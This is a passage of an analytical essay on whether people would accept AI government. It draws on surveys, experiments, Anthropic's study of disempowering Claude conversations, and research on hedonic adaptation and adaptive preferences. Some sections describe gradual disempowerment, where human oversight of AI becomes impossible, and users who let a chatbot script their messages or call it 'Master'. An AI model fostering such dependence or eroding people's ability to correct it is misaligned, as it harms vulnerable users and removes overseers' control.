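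Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. They had been practising for nearly 28 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Zhou mentions research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was highlighting growths. Romańczyk, who helped lead the colonoscopy study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance was probably part of the explanation. Watchfulness should come back faster than a lost skill, but nobody followed the doctors to check whether it did.

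Go players improved with AI while these doctors apparently got worse, possibly because they used it differently. Go players study with a program at home and then compete without it, so they find out straight away whether they have understood. The doctors had help during the task, and when they missed an adenoma on a day without AI, they didn't find out. An AI government could do something similar to the Go players by having human officials regularly decide real cases alone and then comparing their decisions with its own. This would be slower and sometimes worse for the people concerned, which is a reason to expect governments to drop it.

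Automation can also weaken cooperative habits between people. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment by Hirokazu Shirado in which pairs of people remotely drove vehicles towards each other and had to take turns giving way. Automatic steering reduced this turn-taking, and the effect persisted after it was switched off.

### People who ask to be told

People who let a chatbot make decisions about their marriage are deferring to it by choice. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such deference in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured whether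 a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as those about coding, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating counts as agreement even when the human chose "severe".

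Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort at least one of these. Some users asked for the exact words to send a partner, sent them, and came back for the next message. In about 1 conversation in 3,900, users treated Claude as a supreme authority, and some called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

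Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on a script Claude wrote or on its moral judgment, and some wrote that the message they had sent "wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favorable ratings. The ratings came from users who chose to give feedback, and they may not be typical. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users may also have changed.

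Anthropic was studying its own product, and it could see only single conversations, so the figures can't show whether anyone gradually stopped making decisions. They do show that some people want an authority so much that they give AI that role. The study also found more potential for disempowerment among vulnerable users, such as those who were isolated or in crisis. These users may accept AI rule most readily, and they would also be the least able to notice when it was serving them badly.

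### Which parts of subordination do harm?

Most people seem to tolerate ranking below an AI when little else changes. Go professionals chose their field, and they still have human opponents, prize money and fans. They can close a program if its advice annoys them. The player who suffered most publicly had been at the top, and even he had money and fame to fall back on.

Workers managed by software have less to protect them. They can lose income if they refuse too many jobs, and if they leave, their next employer may use similar software. They complain mostly about falling pay, exhausting targets and decisions they can't predict or challenge. The Alibaba experiment suggests that they don't much mind a machine assigning the work if the work stays the same. The Whitehall researchers' emphasis on job control is consistent with this, although the effect of job control on heart disease now looks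 small.

This comparison is inconclusive because couriers differ from Go champions in nearly every way. Couriers would earn less and have less control than Go champions even under a human dispatcher. A fairer test would give the same couriers the same pay and routes, and vary only whether they could refuse a job or appeal a penalty.

Still, the man with the damaged back is more like the courier than the Go player, since the AI controls his income and he can't take his claim elsewhere. He is worse off than the courier in that he has no human judges to appeal to who can overrule the AI. In 2023, drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud won a case against the company in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled that human staff had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

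## Would people accept being governed by AI?

Most Americans say they would not accept being governed by AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a November survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked just over 2,000 adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent had a negative view of a future run by AI, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

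Teslo may go too far in concluding that people are rejecting "AI gone right". In January, Blue Rose had asked whether AI more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people", and 69 per cent chose harmful. People who expect superintelligent AI to hurt them will naturally refuse to be ruled by it, even if a pollster describes a hopeful version. Their refusal doesn't show how they would feel about an AI government they believed would treat them well.

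The 69 per cent figure comes from *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a set of slides by Blue Rose Research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a pro-technology think tank in Washington, attacked the slides in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), which calls them a Democratic Party messaging document. The last slide does report how much campaign videos increase support for Democrats, and it includes the script of one that claims AI will eliminate 75 per cent of jobs within five years.

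ITIF also has a good case against a question about the government's priorities. Respondents could choose to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits, or to encourage innovation, even if companies profit while eliminating jobs. Hardly anyone likes the sound of companies profiting while eliminating jobs, so the result, 58 per cent to 20 in favour of helping workers, reveals little about policy. ITIF is less convincing when it accuses Blue Rose of burying the finding that Americans were almost evenly split between optimism and pessimism about AI, because that finding is on the same slide as the 69 per cent. The question about superhuman AI was also evenly worded, although Blue Rose has a political purpose and chose which questions to ask.

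Small changes in wording can affect survey results considerably. In the November survey, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it. The button question did not let people choose a slowdown. Similarly, 72 per cent told Blue Rose that they opposed legal rights for AI, while Anthis and Ladak (2024) found 38 per cent support in 2023 for giving such rights to *sentient* AI. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the difference between 59 and 68 per cent. It is safer to conclude that most people object to AI rule, because surveys with other sponsors and other questions also suggest this.

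### A world without work

In the November survey, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports that younger people and non-voters were the most likely to see the freedom to pursue their own interests as a good thing, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent did. Most respondents thought jobs provide dignity and purpose.

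They also preferred a government guarantee of a job to a universal basic income. Similarly, in a Blue Rose survey in March, 54 per cent wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for workers replaced by AI, while 17 per cent wanted it to give people money.

These answers fit the evidence that people don't get used to unemployment. But long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they still had no work. Someone who imagines a jobless world may be picturing unemployment, with its shame and worry about money, when living in that world might feel more like retirement. People were clearly thinking about money, since the most popular answer to who should own the robots was that every citizen should own an equal share.

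### Who makes the final call?

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey that asked 5,154 adults about uses of AI that are easier to picture than an AI running the world: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45 and 54 per cent said AI shouldn't be used at all. More people supported using AI as an assistant, with 34 per cent in favour for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

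People seem to have become used to AI without becoming much more willing to obey it. The share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026, but the share who were confident in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46 per cent. In Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, an earlier survey from the same project, 7 to 9 per cent of the state's residents said they would let AI make final decisions of this kind.

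Even the 46 per cent may partly reflect how Rutgers worded the question. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that only 29 per cent thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest. YouGov (2026) found that more people trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions (32 per cent) than ethical ones (23 per cent), which suggests that more people expect AI to treat everyone alike than to treat them well.

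The Rutgers participants had signed up for online surveys, so they were not a random sample. The researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age and race and weighted the answers to match the population, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. People who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than the general population. If so, the survey would understate opposition to AI.

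Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The two organisations use a panel that NORC recruits from randomly selected homes. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Many people apparently care about being able to take power back from AI, and a contented population could lose that ability without noticing.

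### Helping politicians or replacing them

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports surveys from November 2024 that asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported two uses of AI in politics. One was AI that helped members of parliament decide better, and the other was "AI or robots" making the decisions in politicians' place. People answered on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). The analysis covers 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan.

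| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping parliamentarians | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots deciding for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Nearly four in five Britons chose 1, rejecting AI decision-making outright. In Japan, AI that replaced politicians was only slightly less popular than AI that helped them. Pickering and colleagues mention Japan's long-standing acceptance of robots, but Japanese respondents also tend to choose the middle of a scale more often than Western ones, which could explain part of the difference.

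The word "robots" may have put some people off because it suggests a physical machine in parliament. The analysis also excludes a quarter of the British sample and about a fifth of the Japanese sample because they answered "don't know" or skipped a question needed for the analysis. People with no settled view might be the easiest to win over, so the published averages may make opinion look firmer than it is.

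In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide, contrary to the expectation that people want AI rule because they have given up on politicians. In Britain, trust in government had no clear link to support for replacing politicians with AI, but it was linked to support for using AI to help them. British graduates were more supportive than others of AI as an assistant to politicians and less supportive of it as a replacement.

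König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, tested whether support depends on what people think democracy is for. In the survey, 1,115 Germans rated six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to an AI that stands for election. Support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. About 10 per cent of respondents rated replacing politicians at or above the midpoint.

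König also asked people how they thought democratic politics should work. Some see it as a continuing argument between groups with different values, in which citizens can always challenge a decision. Others think that experts should find the best answer, that politicians should carry out the single true will of the people, or that government should satisfy whatever preferences people have.

These views made almost no difference to whether people accepted AI in public offices or as an adviser to politicians. They mattered only when AI would replace politicians. In that case, people who valued argument and challenge were more opposed, and people who wanted politics to express a single popular will appear to have been more opposed too. People were more supportive if they thought anything that satisfied people's preferences was good enough. Surprisingly, people who wanted experts in charge were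 not more supportive of AI. Perhaps those who trust economists and doctors do so because of their training and professional standing, which an AI lacks even if its answers are good.

König's results therefore give some idea of who would object to an AI that governed well. People who think government exists to deliver what people want would have no obvious complaint if an AI delivered it, but those who think citizens should keep arguing about what to want would lose something even if every service improved.

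König also explains why some polls seem to show that Europeans would welcome AI rulers. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI. Approval ranged from about 45 per cent in Germany and the Netherlands to 65 per cent in Spain, but anyone who wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes, whatever they thought of AI.

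### More trust, less control

Polls record what people think of AI in government, but not which features of it they object to. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) varied those features in an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Everyone read three short descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail decisions, each randomly chosen from five versions.

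In one version, human officials process welfare claims. A standard claim takes four to six weeks, officials sometimes contradict one another, and people in urgent need have to wait. In another, an AI processes every claim, often approves simple ones within a day, and applies the same rules to everyone. The other three versions each add a problem to the same AI system. One is dependency, because the office has dismissed so many officials that it could hardly go back to human decisions. The other two concern contestability, or whether people can challenge a decision, and assessability, or whether anyone can tell how the AI reached it.

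After each description, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted government and how much they felt that they and their country were losing control over important decisions.

| Version | What happens in the welfare office | Sense of lost control, averaged over all three services |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | Claims take weeks and decisions vary | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | Decisions are quick, cheap and consistent | 4.50 |
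| AI with dependency | The remaining staff can barely check the AI | 5.43 |
| AI with low contestability | Officials approve decisions unread, and AI handles the first appeal | 5.36 |
| AI with low assessability | Nobody knows which criteria the AI applies | 5.43 |

When the description of the AI was entirely positive, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, or about a third of a standard deviation, but people's sense of lost control also rose by a quarter of a standard deviation. When the description included a problem, the sense of lost control was 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations higher than in the version with human officials, and trust was lower. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

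Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government introduces AI because it works, and this wins it some trust. The government then uses AI more widely, until people notice that nobody can check it or take the work back. The experiment compared people who had read about these problems with people who had not, but didn't follow anyone through that sequence. The pattern also depends on the public eventually learning of the problems, so a government that controlled what people heard about its AI might keep their trust for much longer.

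The effects are probably also smaller than they look. One of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government can be relied on to make "quick and good decisions", and people had just read that the AI was quick. One of the statements used to measure control referred to decisions by "anonymous forces", and the tax version of the contestability problem mentioned "an anonymous machine". Some people may have been repeating what they had read. The descriptions of the problems were also heavily loaded, with one ending in a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus".

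No version included human officials who were quick, or human officials whom nobody could challenge. Trust might therefore have risen because people prefer a good office to a bad one, whoever runs it. People might also feel just as powerless before a human office that gave no reasons and heard no appeals. To find out how much the AI itself matters, researchers would need to test a human office with the same strengths and faults as the AI one.

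In the contestability version of the welfare story, an AI handles the review, as it did for the man with the damaged back. Unlike him, claimants in the story can still reach a human if they persist with a formal complaint. People felt a severe loss of control even with that last resort, so they would presumably consider his situation worse.

### How much human involvement do people want?

Governments often promise to keep a human involved. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, tested how much this matters to people in an experiment with 2,143 people in Britain in December 2019. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary systems for issuing work visas or parking permits. The systems differed at random in several ways, including their accuracy, their cost, whether applicants could appeal, and how much of the decision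 the algorithm made (25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). Because each feature varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

People preferred systems in which humans made most of the decision for visas, and for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had a lot of discretion over who got a parking permit, people preferred to limit the human share of the decision to 25 per cent. They may have worried that officials would favour their friends. A similar worry may explain why warehouse workers in China judged a machine's assignments fairer than a person's.

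In all three cases, human involvement mattered less than accuracy and cost, and did little to make up for a system's other faults. People also preferred systems that allowed appeals and explained how the algorithm worked. This suggests that having an official sign off on decisions would reassure people less than making the system accurate and letting them challenge its mistakes.

Every system in the experiment used some AI, however, so people could not reject it altogether. The stakes were also low. Someone who cares mainly about the price of a parking permit might want much more human involvement in a decision about their liberty, and the Rutgers participants were less willing to let AI assist with parole than with hiring.

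### Which humans?

Someone who wants humans to make all major decisions may be thinking of humans they voted for. The political scientist Matthew DiGiuseppe has studied whether people would prefer AI to their political opponents. People who see the other party as dangerous might accept an AI that belongs to neither side as a second choice. Both sides might then agree to give it power they would refuse each other, even though most people on each side would rather govern themselves.

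That would work only if people saw the AI as neutral, and opinion in the United States suggests that they may not. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a change of president, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Rutgers doesn't establish why this reversal happened, but a likely reason is that people judge AI partly by who seems to be in charge of it. If an AI government took office under one party, that party's opponents might distrust it too.

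### Opinions about something nobody has tried

Nobody who answered these surveys has lived under AI rule, and many know little about AI. The Rutgers researchers asked people whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Daily users of AI scored 49 per cent. *What does the public think about AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, adds that the term "AI" covers many things and that its meaning keeps changing, so one person asked about an AI government may imagine a chatbot and another a superintelligence.

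People can know that they want a human judge without understanding the technology, so their answers are good evidence of what they would support now. Most Americans would oppose an open proposal to hand power to AI, which gives politicians seeking re-election a reason to take that opposition into account. The distinction between AI helping and AI deciding is unlikely to result from how the questions were worded, because it appears in four countries and in surveys that asked about it in different ways.

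Public opinion offers much less protection against gradual disempowerment, because people could oppose AI rule in every poll and still come under it without being asked for their consent. For example, a council can buy software to sort welfare claims, then stop replacing the officials who check it. Each step might resemble the benefits-only version in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, which people broadly liked.

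The surveys are least reliable for predicting how people would feel after ten years of AI rule, because living under it may reverse their initial support or opposition. They also can't show whether people would be right to object.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents. It appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

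At its appointment, Diella was a tool with far less authority than its title of minister suggested. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, and the president's decree made Rama, a politician whom voters could remove, legally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Rama said that decisions about tenders would move to Diella step by step, but the government did not explain how humans would oversee those decisions.

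Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested noisily when Diella addressed parliament by video. On social media, some Albanians joked that even Diella would end up corrupt, or that the stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame. These reactions aren't a representative survey, and they were responses to an announcement rather than to years of decisions by a machine. But the people joking had noticed that an AI's inability to take bribes doesn't stop the people it depends on from taking them. In December 2025, the head of the state agency that had developed Diella was put under house arrest by prosecutors investigating rigged tenders.

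## Would people who object beforehand come round afterwards?

Most Americans say they would not accept government by AI, but those who object may be overestimating how long it would upset them. Psychologists who study affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings, have repeatedly found that people expect bad events to hurt for longer than they do.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), the best-known work on the subject, asked 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be after winning or losing their bid for tenure, a permanent post. On a scale from 1 to 7, they expected to average 5.90 over the first five years if they won and 3.42 if they lost. Among former assistant professors who had faced the decision in the previous five years, winners reported 5.24 and losers 4.71. The losers were happier than the forecasters expected,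 but there were only seven of them, and people who badly wanted tenure may have worked harder to get it, leaving losers who cared less about it.

Gilbert and colleagues think that people console themselves after a setback, for instance by deciding that the hiring committee was biased or that they never much wanted the job. People do this without noticing, so they leave it out of their predictions of how they will feel. They also forget that other things will happen in the meantime, and they may imagine a different event from the one that occurs. That last error is very likely with AI government, because nobody has seen it.

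To test the first explanation, the researchers had female students apply for a $25 job by answering questions into a microphone. Half were led to believe that three business students would judge them on relevant questions and reject them only if all three agreed. The rest believed that one student would decide, using questions that had little to do with the job. Both groups expected to be about 2 points less happy, on a ten-point scale, ten minutes after a rejection. Ten minutes after everyone got a rejection letter, students who thought a panel had judged them were 1.26 points less happy than when they arrived, while those who thought one student had decided were as happy as before. This second group hadn't foreseen how easily they could dismiss an arbitrary decision.

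This is discouraging for people who lose out under a very accurate AI. If a clerk had refused the man with the damaged back, he could tell himself that she had been careless. That would be harder to believe of an AI that was nearly always right. In another experiment, Gilbert and colleagues gave students unflattering assessments of their personalities. The source that students could easily dismiss was a computer program, and the one they couldn't was a pair of experienced clinicians. Many people might now find the program harder to dismiss than the clinicians.

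### Cheerful but still opposed

People can feel happy again while still objecting. In 1994, Gilbert and colleagues interviewed voters leaving a Texas polling station, and reached 25 of them again a month after George W. Bush had won the governorship. Bush's opponents had expected their happiness to be 4.07 out of 7 if he won, but it was 5.33. Their rating of him as a governor had also risen, from 2.93 to 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

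Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that studies like this one compare two different things: researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be in general, then later ask how happy they are without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues questioned 394 students before and after Barack Obama beat John McCain in 2008. McCain's supporters had predicted happiness of about 3 out of 9. Those who later rated their happiness in general gave much higher ratings, but those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory gave ratings about as low as they had predicted. In a follow-up study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question thought it was asking how they felt when the election came to mind.

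Levine and colleagues pooled 84 studies and found that people considerably overestimated how much an event would affect their feelings when they were asked, after a delay, how they felt in general (0.80 standard deviations). The error was smaller when they were asked, after a delay, how they felt about the event itself (0.37, and possibly zero). Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis had left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that people do overestimate how much events will affect their general mood, but predict their feelings about the event itself fairly well.

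If that is right, polls about AI rule could show accurately whether people would dislike it but not how they would feel on an ordinary day. People who hate the idea most may even underestimate their reaction. *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Donald Trump's supporters generally overestimated how strongly the result would affect them, but those with the most negative beliefs about Joe Biden felt more intense emotions than they had predicted.

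Losing an election can also hurt for longer than the Texas study suggests. Stavrova (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, reports seven surveys of 623 Americans, from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it. Democratic supporters' well-being, optimism and sense of personal control fell when the results came in, and the changes lasted up to four months. The same measures rose among Republicans. Some of the unhappiness in the last survey may have been a reaction to the actions of the new government, which had taken office about a month earlier.

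### Illness and disability

Serious illness may be a better comparison than elections, since AI rule might change daily life a lot and elections change it very little for most people. People with kidney failure who are on haemodialysis typically spend several hours attached to a machine three times a week. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared such patients with healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. Both groups carried handheld computers for a week and recorded their moods throughout.

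Riis and colleagues found no evidence that kidney patients were less happy than healthy people, a result the healthy people had not predicted. Before the study week began, the patients rated their typical mood slightly higher than the healthy group did, at 0.78 against 0.67, according to the World Database of Happiness, though chance could explain the difference. The patients also misjudged the effect of illness, since the British Psychological Society reports that they thought they would have been much happier if they had never had kidney disease.

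But nobody had measured the patients' moods before they fell ill, and the unhappiest may have declined to take part. Panel surveys suggest that people adapt less fully. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas tracked 951 people in German and British panels from before they became disabled until, on average, five to seven years afterwards. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated a larger recovery from British data, with people regaining 30 to 50 per cent of the well-being they had lost, depending on how severe the disability was.

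These results conflict less than they appear to, because the dialysis study measured passing moods, while panel surveys mostly measure how people judge their lives as a whole. Long-term unemployed Germans also did much worse on life judgments than on mood. A patient may enjoy lunch with friends as much as anyone and still think that their life has gone badly.

People who have just become disabled can also be too hopeful. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012) studied patients with new disabilities, such as amputations. The patients expected their well-being to improve significantly, but later reported little improvement.

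### Does hope get in the way?

*Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports on 71 patients who had recently had their bowels diverted into a bag outside the body, usually by a colostomy. The operation might later be reversed for 41 of them and was permanent for the other 30. Between one week and six months after they left hospital, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale fell from 4.44 to 3.95 among patients who might have a reversal and rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those who would not. Both groups had similar trouble with symptoms such as leaking bags. Smith and colleagues suggest that people put off coming to terms with a loss if they think it will end, and that the prospect of a better life makes the present one look worse.

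The type of operation depended mostly on anatomy, but the groups differed in other ways. Cancer was the reason for surgery in 18 of the 30 permanent patients and only 7 of the 41 others, though the researchers adjusted for this. A bigger problem is that only 33 patients provided figures at both the start and the end. The researchers excluded the answers of 13 people in the reversible group who said in the last survey that their operation had already been reversed. The 14 who remained were therefore still waiting for a reversal that many others in their group had already had. Disappointment at the delay could explain their decline just as well as hope does.

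A randomised experiment supports the explanation based on hope, though much less was at stake. In 2002, Gilbert and Jane Ebert had photography students choose one of their own prints to keep. Students who could still swap their print over the next few days later liked it less than students whose choice was final, a difference the students had not expected.

These findings create a trade-off for anyone designing AI-led governance. A population that can take power back has some protection if the AI turns out badly, but people who keep hoping for the return of human government may be slower to adapt. A government that cared only about contentment might be tempted to declare AI rule permanent. Hardly anyone would choose to give up the chance of reversal just to become content sooner. Similarly, Smith and colleagues don't think doctors should recommend permanent colostomies when temporary ones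 are possible, even though patients may adapt better to permanent ones.

The conflict may also be milder than it looks, because expecting change is probably what unsettles people. The colostomy patients could hope for another operation within months. A country could keep trained officials and a legal power to dismiss the AI without anyone expecting to use that power soon, much as most people could move to another town but seldom think about it.

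### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's residents came round to a congestion charge while they could still get rid of it. In January 2006, the city began a seven-month trial in which drivers paid to cross a cordon around the centre. *The Stockholm congestion charges* gives the price as €1 to €2 a crossing, up to €6 a day. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that attitudes had worsened between the decision to hold the trial and its start. The table combines figures from TransportXtra's *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, ACCESS Magazine (2016) and Corporate Knights' *Toward car-free cities*.

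| When | Share in favour | What people were answering |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the trial | 34% | Would they probably vote for permanent charges? |
| Last poll during the trial | 54% | Did they support the trial? |
| Referendum, September 2006 | 52–53% | Should the charge become permanent? |
| 2007 | 66% | Did they support the charge? |
| 2013 | Over 70% | Did they support the charge? |

The first two figures exaggerate the change a little, because a trial is easier to support than a permanent charge. Voters in most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own referendums rejected the charge. Still, support roughly doubled in seven years.

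People may have changed their minds partly because the charge worked. TransportXtra reports that traffic across the cordon fell by 22 per cent during the trial and almost returned to its old level afterwards, so people had seen the city with and without the charge before they voted. But Eliasson argues that drivers cannot have changed their minds only because they had underestimated the benefits.

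Press coverage may have helped change people's minds. *Development public attitudes towards Stockholm congestion trial* reports that almost half of the people in a county-wide survey said their attitude had changed during the trial, mostly for the better. Over the same period, the share of positive articles rose and the share of neutral ones fell, while the share of negative articles hardly changed. Journalists may have persuaded their readers or followed them. People's memories don't help much in deciding which, since Eliasson said in a 2012 talk that more than half of those who had changed their minds believed they had liked the charge all along.

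In a later study, *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) surveyed residents of Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, before and after it introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. Attitudes improved there too, although people's beliefs about the costs and benefits had changed little. The paper attributes most of the improvement to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever arrangement already exists.

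The improvement in Gothenburg did not last. After a year, opinion was evenly divided, according to *Cities open up to traffic congestion charging*, an article from KTH, the Stockholm university where Börjesson worked. In September 2014, about 57 per cent of voters rejected the charge in an advisory referendum, but the city kept it. *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, a comparison of the two cities over ten years, found that support had grown in Stockholm but declined in Gothenburg. Börjesson told KTH that Gothenburg had less congestion to relieve, and that its campaign had made the mistake of presenting the charge as a way to raise money. Overruling the voters probably reduced support too, though nobody has isolated its effect.

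### Would AI rule be more like Stockholm or Gothenburg?

People who object to AI rule would be most likely to come round if they could see it working. An AI that cut the wait for a benefit decision from six weeks to a day would bring an improvement people could see, as Stockholm's emptier streets were. If an AI mainly saved the treasury money, the benefit would be harder to see, as it was in Gothenburg. Objectors would also need to share in the improvement, because a faster decision would not console someone whose claim the AI had refused.

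Their reaction would probably also depend on how often AI rule reminded them of what they had lost. The Texas professors lost something once and could then think about other things, but disabled people may be reminded of their loss every morning. Most citizens might rarely deal with the AI directly, so their mood could recover even if they had voted against it, but people who relied on it for their income would be reminded every month.

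Stockholm's residents also made the final decision, by voting after the trial had ended. A government could copy this only if the handover to AI could be undone. It could let an AI run one service in one town for a fixed period, return the service to human officials, and then hold a vote.

Present opposition is therefore weak evidence that people would be miserable under AI rule, but better evidence that they would go on disliking it whenever they thought about it. Politicians would be unwise to dismiss the opposition by saying that people get used to things, because status quo bias would increase support for a bad AI government as much as for a good one. The same bias probably adds to the opposition now, since people live under human government. Stockholm's voters came closest to avoiding this bias, because they had lived both with and without the charge in the same year.

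## If people became content under AI rule, would that be enough?

Stockholm's residents came to like their congestion charge while they could still vote it down. If people came to like AI rule after losing every alternative, their approval would be harder to interpret. They might have found it a good arrangement, or they might have stopped wanting what they could no longer have. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting their wants to the options they have left.

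### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he no longer wants them. Elster thought this was a serious problem for anyone who judges societies only by how satisfied people are.

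Elster didn't object to every adjustment. People can deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended, and he called this character planning. The fox changes his mind without noticing. He also belittles the grapes he can't reach, whereas people who plan their character usually find more to like in what they have.

Suppose an AI takes over the work of a town council, and a woman who has been a councillor for twenty years joins a choir. Five years later she says she wouldn't go back. If she has come to love singing, she may have found a good way to live. If she says politics was always squalid, though she fought five elections to stay in it, Elster would suspect sour grapes. As a partial safeguard, he suggested that a want can't be mere resignation if the person is free to act otherwise. Her contentment would be more convincing if she could still stand for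 a council that made real decisions.

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people who had very little and didn't complain. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine began, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen later pointed out that people in Kerala, who live longer than other Indians, report more illness than people in Bihar, who die much younger. Education and access to doctors probably make people better at noticing that they are ill.

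People who reported no loss under AI might likewise have become unable to notice one. Sen could check what people said against death rates, but we have no similar measure of how much self-rule a person needs.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and seem not to have thought their situation wrong until a government programme gave them information about it. She responded to this problem by naming ten capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, and argued that a society fails its members if it leaves them below a minimum level of any capability, whatever they say about it. The list includes health, play and control over one's environment, which covers taking an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life.

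An AI government that nobody could influence would fail on that last item, no matter how healthy people were. Nussbaum requires only that people be able to take part in politics, so the councillor could spend every evening at choir practice and still lack nothing on the list, as long as she could return to politics. However, anyone who doubts that taking part still matters once an AI governs better than people do will also doubt that it belongs on the list.

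### Who can say that a preference doesn't count?

Nearly everyone has adaptive preferences. A boy who wanted to be an astronaut may become a contented physics teacher, and it would be odd to tell him that his contentment was a mistake. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth acting on. His test was whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. If the councillor thinks carefully about her love of singing and endorses it, she has as good a reason to sing as any other preference would give her, even though she took it up only because the council had no work for her. But the standards she uses to judge it may also have adapted to her situation.

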